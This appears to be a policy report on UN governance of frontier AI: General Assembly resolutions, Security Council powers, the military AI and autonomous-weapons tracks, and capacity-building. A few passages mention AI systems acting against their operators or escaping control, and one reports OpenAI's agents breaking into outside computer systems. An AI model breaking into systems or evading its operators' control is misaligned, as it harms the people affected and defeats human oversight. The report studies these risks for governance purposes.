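Neither treaty binds companies directly. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and those states pass laws that bind people and companies on their territory. The cybercrime convention, for instance, requires its parties to make certain acts crimes under domestic law and to ensure that companies can be held liable for them. A treaty on AI would apply to OpenAI or DeepSeek in the same indirect way, and only if the United States or China joined it.

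The AI column lacks a negotiating mandate, and no resolution since March 2024 has supplied one. The cybercrime vote suggests that American opposition alone could not prevent a mandate. Russia's AI draft of November 2026 won 79 votes in committee, the same number that opened the cybercrime negotiations, but the match is suggestive at most. A government that votes for wider access to technology may not want a treaty that restricts it, and CNews notes that the Russian draft excludes all military uses of AI.

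### Do the AI resolutions pass the 1996 test?

The early AI resolutions had stronger support at adoption than the nuclear ones, as the Assembly adopted both main texts of 2024 without a vote. That agreement has since weakened, as the divided vote on the Russian draft showed. But a split over one later text does not undo the earlier consensus, and many of the objections concerned technology transfer more than safety.

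The resolution's content is a much bigger obstacle. A customary rule has to define states' duties clearly enough that someone could recognise a breach. The clauses on testing and safeguards do not, because a state that does nothing still complies with their wording. The clause on refraining from the use of certain AI systems comes closest. Its first half concerns systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, which already binds states through treaties and custom, so the resolution adds little to their duties. Its second half, on "undue risks", goes further, but no settled rule supports it.

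Governments also show little sign of regarding the texts as law. Vice President Harris welcomed resolution 78/265 as a step "toward establishing clear international norms", which implies that such norms did not yet exist. The US position has since hardened. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that Americans would legislate for themselves and that other governments should do the same, according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). Russia's representative said at the same meeting that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

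Some governments regulate frontier developers, but this state practice rests on their own powers. The European Union, for example, based its AI Act mainly on its authority to regulate its single market, and did not claim to be carrying out an international duty. The ICJ also held in *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969) that a treaty provision can quickly become custom only if practice is extensive and nearly uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For a rule on frontier models, those states would include the United States and China. No customary duty to test such models exists, and one is unlikely to form soon while the United States openly rejects international rules.

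### The Security Council's power to bind

The Security Council can create obligations at once. It has 15 members, of which five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter duties override conflicting duties in other treaties. Its strongest powers are in Chapter VII, and a binding measure under that chapter works as follows:

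1. The Council determines under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.
2. It chooses a response. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as sanctions, and Article 42 covers military action.
3. It adopts a resolution in which it "decides" that states "shall" do something. This takes nine votes, and no permanent member may vote against.
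4. Governments change or enforce their own laws to comply, and those laws bind people and companies.

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and the Security Council has read the phrase broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which no army or government had caused. So no obvious legal barrier prevents the Council from finding that some frontier AI systems threaten the peace.

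Resolution 1540 shows how far the Council can go in controlling private actors. The Council adopted it unanimously on 28 April 2004, less than three months after the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan confessed to having sold nuclear technology abroad through a private network. Existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, but Khan's suppliers included ordinary engineering firms. The resolution requires every state to refrain from helping non-state actors get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt and enforce laws that forbid them to make, acquire or use such weapons. States must also secure the related materials and control their export. A Council committee collects reports on what states have done.

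A similar resolution on AI might require every state to make its developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and protect the weights from theft. The United States would then have to pass a law imposing these requirements, and a company in California would have to comply with that law. Countries without frontier developers would need such a law too, in case one moved there.

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that all countries agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already covers part of this proposal. It obliges states to forbid private groups from developing biological weapons by any means, so a terrorist who used a chatbot to develop one would break the laws it requires. The resolution does not oblige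 anyone to check before a model's release whether the model could give that help, so an AI resolution would add most by covering the stage before release.

Resolution 1540 also drew an objection that would apply to a similar resolution on AI. The Council had traditionally responded to particular crises, but here 15 states were writing general, permanent law for all the others. India complained in 2004 that the Council was acting as a world legislature. Supporters replied that a treaty would have taken years and would not have bound the states that refused to join. The Council had legislated this way once before, in resolution 1373 of 2001, which obliges all states to suppress the financing of terrorism. Both resolutions remain in force, but compliance is uneven, and the Council has not punished states merely for having weak laws.

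The veto is the harder limit, because any permanent member of the Security Council can block a binding measure by voting against it, even when the other 14 members are in favour. An abstention does not block a measure. The United States and China, the two countries that a binding resolution on AI would affect most, can each veto it. No permanent member had comparable interests to protect when the Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004, because none wanted private groups to have nuclear weapons.

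### The Council's meetings on AI

The Council has discussed AI for several years without using these powers. The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. Early concerns were broad. In 2023, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against its use for censorship, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

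On 23 September 2026, France, which held the Council's presidency that month, convened a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The briefing followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into outside computer systems. Besides Amodei, the speakers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the Scientific Panel.

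France had to explain why this was the Council's business and not only that of technology ministries. According to the Center, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. A European diplomat gave a different reason in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, saying that interacting algorithms might one day set off a war. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Amodei also told the members the risks were grave enough to concern the Council, and not just economy or telecommunications ministries.

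The French argument is the legally safer of these. Since resolution 1540, the Council has treated the spread of chemical and biological weapons to private groups as a threat to the peace, and it would need to extend that reasoning only slightly to cover a model that spreads the necessary expertise. A finding that loss of control is itself such a threat would be newer, though the Ebola precedent suggests that the Council could make it. In practice, the Council's votes largely determine what counts as a threat, because no court routinely reviews its findings.

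Kratsios, speaking for the United States, did not dispute that the Council could discuss AI, but he said his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence". "Superintelligence" is President Trump's new word for AI in general. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes his argument: "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." In his view, the UN should help governments share good practice and build their own expertise. He also listed steps the US government had taken, including work with frontier laboratories on testing new models, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

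China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and criticized "certain major Powers" for seeking to keep their technological lead through monopoly. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as saying that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public". This is friendlier to international rules than the American statement, but regulation "by law" could mean Chinese law for Chinese companies. The reported remarks do not commit China to accept binding duties from the Council.

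France and Britain called for stronger oversight. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to draw up common rules within the UN, while Russia wanted a dialogue between governments, based on consensus. One of the five states with a veto had rejected international control outright, and another wanted the controls decided nationally. The published accounts of the meeting record no resolution, agreed statement or vote.

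The Council returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in an open debate on conflict resolution and technological change that President Edgars Rinkēvičs of Latvia was to chair, according to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026). The debate was broader than September's and more focused on military issues. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports that India, for example, spoke about autonomous weapons and terrorists' misuse of AI.

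Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, and a multilateral framework with independent oversight. He said accountability must extend to the companies that build the systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The reports of this debate do not mention a decision by the Council either.

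Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavļuta-Deslandes, told reporters at the start of the month that the Security Council did not intend to set global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. The Assembly can only recommend such rules or open negotiations on a treaty. Latvia and Greece had also created an informal Council expert group on emerging threats, which was due to meet for the first time that November.

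## Which AI the resolutions cover

A text's material scope is the range of AI and AI-related activities it covers. Scope matters even for a recommendation, because its wording may end up in a treaty. The resolutions so far deal more with AI systems than with models, cover civilian and military AI in separate texts, and contain little about AI that has not been built yet.

### Systems and their life cycle

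The preamble of UN General Assembly resolution 78/265 lists eleven stages in the life cycle of AI systems: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. Resolution 78/311 lists the same stages in the same order. Neither resolution defines an AI system or mentions training runs, amounts of computing power or levels of capability.

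The word "model" rarely appears in the resolutions. Large language models come up in the clauses on linguistic diversity. In the preamble of resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly notes the benefits and potential risks of "open models". Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, lists the development of "open artificial intelligence models" among the Dialogue's topics. The Assembly discusses models as things that should learn more languages or be shared, but never mentions testing them.

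There is nevertheless a good case that the life-cycle wording covers a frontier model that its developer has not yet released. The first five stages all come before deployment, and training a neural network is "development" in any ordinary sense. Clause 6(b), on testing, applies "prior to the deployment and use" of a system. Clause 6(h) concerns frameworks for "training and testing" AI systems, and most of the training for a chat application is done on its underlying model. Paragraph 8 also lists designers, developers and evaluators separately from deployers and users, which would be odd if the Assembly had only finished products in mind.

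The argument against covering the model is that the life-cycle stages in the resolution are those of a system. Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January, and in April a software firm starts planning a note-taking tool that runs on it. The tool's life cycle begins with the firm's planning, three months after the training ended. The firm can test its tool, but it had no say in the training, and the laboratory can reply that it never designed a note-taking tool. On this reading, the resolution makes neither organisation responsible for the model itself.

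The broader reading fits most frontier developers better, because they sell chat applications and other systems built on their own models, and training those models is plainly part of developing the systems. The reading is weaker for a developer that only publishes weights and leaves the products to others, but a government could still apply the clause to models without stretching its wording much.

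The lack of any threshold is a more serious problem than the choice of noun. The resolution sets no higher standard for a frontier model than for a spam filter, so a government asked about its record on 6(b) could point to a testing scheme for spam filters.

### How the military exclusion grew

The American resolution excludes military AI only loosely. Its preamble limits the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems to systems "in the non-military domain". But paragraph 5, where the Assembly calls on states to stop using certain systems, refers only to "artificial intelligence systems", without the three adjectives. A campaigner could therefore argue that paragraph 5 also covers an army's surveillance software.

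Clause 6(d) refers to "appropriate civil use", and ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* describes both the American and the Chinese resolutions as focused on civilian applications. The Chinese text is firmer, stating that the whole resolution "does not touch" the development or use of AI for military purposes.

The exclusion of military AI widened again in 2025, while delegations negotiated the terms of reference for the Panel and the Dialogue. The second draft of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* mentioned the non-military domain only in describing the Global Digital Compact and did not exclude military AI from the new bodies' work. The third draft limited the resolution to the non-military domain, borrowing the Chinese wording. The fourth draft applied that limit to the two bodies as well, and the final text kept that version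 almost word for word.

| Version | What the military clause limits | Its main words |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Nothing new; it describes the Compact | "in the non-military domain" |
| Third draft | The resolution | "focuses on", "does not touch" |
| Fourth draft | The resolution and the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue | "limited to", "do not refer to" |
| Final resolution 79/325 | The same as the fourth draft | The same as the fourth draft |

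The change between the third and fourth drafts matters most in practice. Under the third draft, the Panel's scientists could have argued that the limit applied to the resolution and not to their research, and then written a chapter on, for example, language models that help officers choose targets. The final text rules out that argument, although the clause is only in the preamble. The drafts do not bear any delegation's name, so it is not clear from them which governments wanted the stricter wording.

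ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, objected to this kind of division in its response to the American resolution. In its *UN* statement, the group argued that blanket military exemptions are inconsistent with international law and that words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" should apply to armies at least as much as to civilians. It also pointed out that the resolution gives no standard for telling military from civilian AI, especially for dual-use systems.

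The last of these objections is the strongest for general-purpose AI. Unlike a guided missile or a tax program, a model that finds faults in computer code is neither military nor civilian until someone decides whether to exploit the faults or repair them. The exclusion depends on the user's purpose, which the developer may not know during training. The Panel can presumably study how well a model finds such faults, but it cannot study what an army might do with them.

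### The separate track on military AI

According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Assembly took up military AI as a separate subject in 2024, after several groups of governments had discussed it outside the UN. The result was resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored and the First Committee sent to the plenary.

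The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024) repeats the eleven stages in the civilian texts, but applies them to AI "capabilities applied in the military domain" and excludes civilian AI. In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the law of armed conflict and human rights law, applies at every stage. This is a firmer starting point than anything in the American text's testing clauses, but it restates existing law.

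The resolution's other provisions are mild. The Assembly encourages states to keep assessing the implications of military AI and to exchange views, and calls on them to share good practice voluntarily with developing countries. It does not ask armed forces to test systems before using them. In the preamble, the Assembly acknowledges serious dangers, including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war and the spread of military AI to armed groups, and mentions a need for safeguards relating to "human judgment and control over the use of force".

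The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, mainly on subjects other than autonomous weapons. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) summarises their submissions and lists proposals for rules. A second resolution, 80/58 of December 2025, set up informal exchanges in Geneva to discuss that report. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) says it is due to send a factual summary of the exchanges to the First Committee. The resolutions have not led to any rules so far.

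South Korea announced a third resolution in the series in early November 2026. The Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026) reports that the UN had adopted it, but it had probably passed only in committee by then, since the plenary acted on the previous two in December. The same page calls it the UN's only resolution on military AI, but there is also a newer text on nuclear weapons.

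That text, from 2025, concerns AI in the systems that commanders use to control nuclear forces. In it, the Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of those systems until nuclear weapons are gone, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). None of the civilian AI resolutions uses such a strong verb when addressing states.

The stronger wording received less support. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists nine opponents, including six of the nine states that have nuclear weapons: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most of the governments that could carry out the demand therefore rejected it. China did not vote against it.

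| Text | Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, 79/239 | 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Military AI, 80/58 | 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command and control | 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The 2024 figures come from the UN General Assembly's voting record and the 2025 figures from the United Nations. Support for the general resolution rose between 2024 and 2025, but the United States and Russia were among the five countries that opposed it in 2025. Klare (2025) had already highlighted their opposition in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, when the two texts came before the First Committee that November.

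### The talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can select a target and use force against it without a human decision. States negotiate over them separately, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

The Assembly has put pressure on these talks from outside. In November 2023 its First Committee approved a first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reports that the plenary adopted resolution 79/62 in December 2024 by 166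 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and that the resolution created a new forum for discussion. The committee vote in November 2025 was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups. In October 2026, 163 states voted in committee for a further resolution, according to the alliance's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the treaty's experts agreed on a text in September 2026. The parties met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with it. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to start negotiating rules. American and Russian opposition weakened the outcome, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

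On 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. They may also recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Both descriptions are fair. The parties have agreed to produce an instrument for the first time in more than a decade of talks, but Russia can block the result in 2028 and, according to 72news.ru, sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI.

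The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a ban might affect general-purpose AI, because a weapon steered by a large language model would be hard to predict. But the ban would apply to the weapon, so the model's developer could still train the model and sell it for other uses.

### Future systems

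None of the resolutions discussed here mentions artificial general intelligence, superintelligence or loss of control over an AI system. The closest passages are general ones in resolution 78/265, where the Assembly refers in passing to "advanced" systems and recognises the "rapid acceleration" of AI development. In paragraph 8, it also recognises the importance of further discussion so that international approaches "keep pace with the evolution" of AI systems.

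The resolutions do mention human control, but in a narrower sense. In the American resolution, human oversight means that a person can review an automated decision, such as one about a loan. In the nuclear resolution, it means that people keep control of the systems that command the weapons. Researchers who worry about loss of control are thinking of an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that the operators cannot correct or switch off. An oversight clause could help in that case too, but only if the overseers could still control the system.

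The resolutions cover future AI even though they do not mention it. None of them limits "AI systems" to the technology of 2024, so the same clauses would apply to a much more capable system from the start of its design. General wording can remain applicable as technology changes, while a definition of AGI might have taken years to negotiate and been out of date on adoption. The drawback is that the Assembly has not asked anyone to prepare for a particular danger or to decide in advance what test result should delay a release.

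### Four cases

Resolution 78/265 applies to a model that a laboratory trains and uses to write code for its next model, even if it never sells the model. Internal use is still use, and a model with instructions and access to the laboratory's computers is a system by any ordinary definition. Under clause 6(b), the government should encourage testing before that use begins. Clause 6(f), on physical security and the security of AI systems, fits this case well because a thief could copy the weights. The clause on reporting faults fits badly because it relies on users and outsiders, and outsiders cannot examine a model they may not know exists. Resolution 78/311 adds almost nothing to how these provisions apply to such a model.

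More of the texts apply to a developer that publishes its model's weights, and most of them encourage the practice. In the Compact, governments promise to widen access to open models. In resolution 78/311, the Assembly asks states to weigh benefits and risks when they expand the use of open-source AI, and in 79/325 it puts open models on the Dialogue's agenda without mentioning risk. The testing clause in the American resolution matters more for this developer than for any other, since nobody can recall the copies after release. The life cycle fits open models poorly because its final stage is decommissioning, and a developer can shut down its own servers while thousands of copies keep running elsewhere.

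If a company sells one model to hospitals and to an army, the hospitals' use falls under resolution 78/265, which has clauses on privacy, human oversight and redress. The army's use falls under resolution 79/239, in which the Assembly affirms that the laws of war apply and encourages exchanges of views. If the army connects the model to its nuclear command system, the demand for human control also applies.

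But there was only one training run, and both resolutions list development, evaluation and testing among the stages they cover. If the company built the model as a commercial product, its training most naturally counts as civilian, and 6(b) applies. If the army commissioned it, the company could claim the military exclusion, even if it later sold the same weights to hospitals. Neither resolution calls for anyone to warn the army if a hospital discovers a dangerous fault. The Panel could examine the fault in the hospital's version but not its consequences on a battlefield.

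The American resolution covers a model from the time a developer starts to plan it, because its list of stages begins at "pre-design". As with other models, it calls for encouraging the identification of risks during design and testing, before use. Before anyone has a plan, only the general call in paragraph 8 for continued discussion and research applies. The Panel has somewhat more room to consider future models. Its task is to assess "existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which includes forecasts and laboratory experiments on dangers that have not yet arisen outside the laboratory. It can warn governments about such a model years ahead, but its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it cannot tell them to stop a company from building it.

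## Why the resolutions favour present uses and capacity-building

The Assembly's civilian AI resolutions have almost four times as many clauses on capacity-building as on safety, and they cover future systems only in general terms. Five explanations are plausible. The UN treats AI largely as a development matter, developing states are the majority, and negotiators drop disputed wording to reach consensus. The United States and China may also each prefer this emphasis, and governments agree more easily on existing uses than on forecasts.

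All five explanations could be partly true, but they have different implications for any future text. If the choice of committee were the cause, a sponsor could solve the problem by choosing another one, but that would not help if the two leading AI powers don't want duties on their companies.

### The development agenda

Much of the UN's AI work goes through bodies that deal with development. In most years since 2001, the Assembly has adopted a resolution on information technology for development, which now comes from the Second Committee. The 2024 draft, *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development*, has more than 50 operative paragraphs, mostly on subjects such as broadband, prices and digital skills. AI has been added to this older material. Paragraph 5 calls for more languages in the training data of large language models, and paragraph 44 adds "artificial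 intelligence capacity-building centres" to a list of forms of help that closely resembles the one in China's resolution. In the preamble, the Assembly describes AI's possible harms as obstacles to sustainable development and gives labour markets as the example.

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that advises on technology policy, took the same approach when it considered AI in April 2026. Its main paper, the UN Secretary-General's *Science, technology and innovation in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), focuses on how policymakers in developing countries can design innovation policies that use AI and limit its risks.

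But sponsors can choose where to introduce a resolution. The United States and China both took their 2024 resolutions directly to the plenary, where they could have proposed any subject within the Charter's very wide limits. The United States chose to make the 2030 Agenda the purpose of its text. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, also looks beyond development. At the opening of the Global Dialogue in July 2026, he named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his four priorities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The development agenda therefore explains the resolutions' vocabulary better than it explains what their sponsors left out.

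### A majority without frontier models

The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together with China, can win almost any vote in the Assembly if its members stay together. Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group when the Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, he said that AI could transform public services, health and education, but only under international governance that gives fair access and keeps divides from widening. He stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency. He also said that the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but that nobody should take this as a retreat from its core priorities, notably "robust capacity-building" and a meaningful role in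 AI processes.

Denmark spoke for the European Union, which had wanted an independent panel and a dialogue open to companies, scientists and campaigners as well as governments. Its delegate welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant. He also said the panel and dialogue would help build member states' "capacity on AI" by sharing knowledge, which would particularly benefit developing countries. The EU has its own binding rules for general-purpose models, but at the UN it presented a scientific panel as a form of capacity-building. In the UN's summary, neither speaker mentions frontier models or the testing of AI systems.

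These priorities match most governments' circumstances. In 2024, 59% of UN member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, according to the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Governments in those countries are more likely to ask for engineers and electricity than for rules on AI laboratories in other countries.

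Numbers alone do not explain this result. Strict rules for frontier developers would place little direct burden on countries that have none, so a majority of such countries might be expected to vote for them, just as the non-nuclear majority has repeatedly voted for resolutions condemning nuclear weapons. The most likely difference is that most developing countries want AI for themselves. They need foreign companies and governments to supply it, and some may fear that strict safety rules would become a reason to withhold it. The Group's emphasis on sovereignty and access is consistent with this explanation, though its delegate did not give it as a reason.

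### The 2024 votes on agreed wording

The Assembly does not always drop wording that a major power opposes, as the votes of 26 November 2024 on the information technology resolution show. Uganda had introduced the draft for the Group of 77 and China. Two months earlier, world leaders had adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote, and the Western delegations wanted some of its language in the new text.

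Hungary, for the European Union, proposed adding an opening statement to one preambular paragraph and leaving the rest unchanged. In the UN General Assembly's copy of the amendment, the new text is that "our digital cooperation rests on international law", including the UN Charter, human rights law and the 2030 Agenda. According to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*, Hungary's delegate said that the amendment would restore references to international law deleted from the draft, and called the deletion a "collective loss". Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, supported the amendment and asked delegations to be consistent about wording based on the Pact for the Future.

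The United States wanted to change a paragraph on the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and campaigners. The Group's draft called it "the forum for multi-stakeholder dialogue on various matters". According to the UN General Assembly's record, the American version called it the "primary" platform for discussing internet governance. The American delegate pointed out that this was agreed language from paragraph 28 of the Compact.

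The committee rejected both amendments. Hungary and the United States then called for separate votes on the two unamended paragraphs and lost those too.

| Vote in the Second Committee, 26 November 2024 | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU amendment on international law | 66 | 100 | 1 |
| US amendment on the Internet Governance Forum | 57 | 107 | 5 |
| Keep the preambular paragraph without the EU's addition | 115 | 51 | 2 |
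| Keep the Forum paragraph without the US change | 119 | 51 | 0 |

After four divided votes, the committee approved the text as a whole without a vote. Russia distanced itself from the consensus for the opposite reason to Western states. Its delegate objected that the Pact and the Compact put non-state actors on the same level as states, and said it was "unacceptable to cater to the needs of Western companies".

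So a phrase that every government let through in September could be rejected in November. Agreed language gives negotiators a good starting point, but a majority can still reject it if it has changed its mind or never liked the phrase. The United States and the EU also had no veto in practice. The majority kept out words that the United States and the EU wanted, and both still let the resolution pass.

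Chile, Colombia, Morocco, South Africa and Uruguay, all members of the Group of 77, broke with the majority and voted for the EU amendment. Of these, only Chile also voted for the American one. The EU's reference to international law evidently drew more sympathy than the American phrase about who should lead discussion of the internet. The dispute over that phrase continued into the Assembly's review of internet and digital policy in December 2025. The United Nations reports that Venezuela, speaking there for a group of states, complained that the Forum could not let governments play their part "on an equal footing".

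None of the four votes concerned AI. The paragraphs on training data and AI centres passed without an amendment or a separate vote. This supports a narrower version of the consensus explanation, that capacity-building stays in the text because hardly anyone has a reason to oppose it, particularly when technology is transferred only "on mutually agreed terms". The votes do not show that consensus removed rules on frontier models, because neither amendment proposed any.

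A year later the committee tried a more conciliatory method. According to the UN General Assembly's catalogue, Jenni Mikkola of Finland, one of the committee's vice-chairs, submitted a text based on informal consultations. The committee still had to vote, and approved the text by 174 to 2, with Argentina and the United States against and Israel abstaining. The plenary approved it on 15 December 2025 by 181 to 2, with one abstention, according to the UN General Assembly's *Information and communications technologies for sustainable development* (2025).

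The American vote is weak evidence of US views on AI in particular, because by then the United States was opposing much of the Second Committee's development work, whatever the subject. The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025) shows that it also voted that month against texts on consumer product safety, commodities, trade and debt.

### American and Chinese interests

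Current American hostility to international control of AI cannot explain the 2024 texts, because every safety clause in the count comes from the American resolution, and a government that only wanted to keep safety out would not have written them.

American interests explain the softness of those clauses better than their subject matter does. The Biden administration kept binding duties for its own executive order, so it could spread its vocabulary of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without giving other governments a say over American companies. The generous provisions on help for developing countries probably also helped attract co-sponsors, although the resolution does not record what any of them asked for in return.

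China's reasons for sponsoring capacity-building are easier to see. It has models and equipment to offer, many of its leading models are free to download, and a training centre abroad brings goodwill and future customers. A resolution on capacity-building also places no obligations on Chinese developers. China's resolution calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment". The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Beijing could cite this phrase to oppose those restrictions, although the resolution doesn't mention them.

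The help can still be sincere, and a joint laboratory is useful to Zambia whatever China gains from it. But the United States and China, the two states able to impose duties on nearly all frontier developers, had each found a kind of AI resolution that left those duties out. The United States has since opposed even the milder texts, while China can keep sponsoring them and give up little by doing so.

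### Known uses and contested forecasts

Governments can see a chatbot giving false medical advice, but experts disagree about whether a future model might escape its operators' control. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) make a similar distinction between the risks of frontier AI. Their report comes from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and its contributors include staff of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They find that criminal misuse, damage to reliable information and failures of critical systems have already caused considerable harm. They say catastrophic risks could have far-reaching consequences, but that researchers do not yet understand well what would trigger them.

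This does not mean that governments should wait. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before release, with thresholds set in advance, because some consequences would be hard to reverse. In July 2026, according to Capital FM, the UN's Scientific Panel said that by the time the evidence is good enough, it may be too late to put effective safeguards in place.

Governments, including those of the United States and China, have also been willing to endorse a warning about such risks. The declaration of the AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in November 2023, mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from general-purpose AI (quoted in Natorski). Resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted four months later, contains no comparable sentence, although the science had not become more doubtful in the meantime.

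The participants and the purpose had changed since the Bletchley Declaration. Britain had invited fewer than 30 countries to a meeting about safety, while the United States was seeking the support of all 193 UN member states for a resolution about development. The declaration was also only a warning. A rule would have to specify which tests to run and which results delay a release, and scientific disagreement makes both hard to settle. Uncertainty is therefore a good explanation for why the resolution sets no thresholds, but a poor one for why it doesn't mention the danger at all.

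The number of members seeking access to AI and the interests of the leading AI powers together best explain the resolutions' focus. Most members want access, while the two leading powers, the United States and China, prefer that the UN not bind their companies. Capacity-building gives the first group something to ask for and requires very little of the second. Both groups are familiar with the language of the development agenda, and the wish for consensus keeps them using it. A sponsor who wanted rules for frontier models would have to offer the majority something in exchange, most obviously access, and would still have to overcome the reluctance of the United States and China.

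### Capacity-building as a form of governance

Capacity-building is arguably not an alternative to safety rules, because a state needs evaluators to enforce any rule about AI, whether it comes from its own parliament or from a treaty. Suppose Kenya allowed hospitals to use only chatbots that had passed a safety test. The developer would send the regulator a report, and the regulator would need someone who could judge whether the tests covered the right dangers, whether the developer ran them on the version now on sale, and whether the results hold for patients who write in Swahili. Without such a person, the regulator would have to accept or reject the report without checking it.

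In his financing report, the UN Secretary-General argues that a basic level of AI capacity equips legislators and regulators to write effective laws and guidelines for industry, and enables a country to take a real part in negotiating international standards. Natorski notes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important international work on AI governance, so on this view, training a negotiator from a small country already changes who writes the rules.

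There is evidence of the shortage even in better-prepared countries. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh used 22 indicators to compare 24 countries, based on public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did fairly well on institutions and organisation, but worse on testing, checking compliance and accountability. Fewer than 30% (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. The sample isn't representative of the UN's membership, and the indicators measure published arrangements more than performance. Still, AI institutions are evidently easier to create than teams that can test models.

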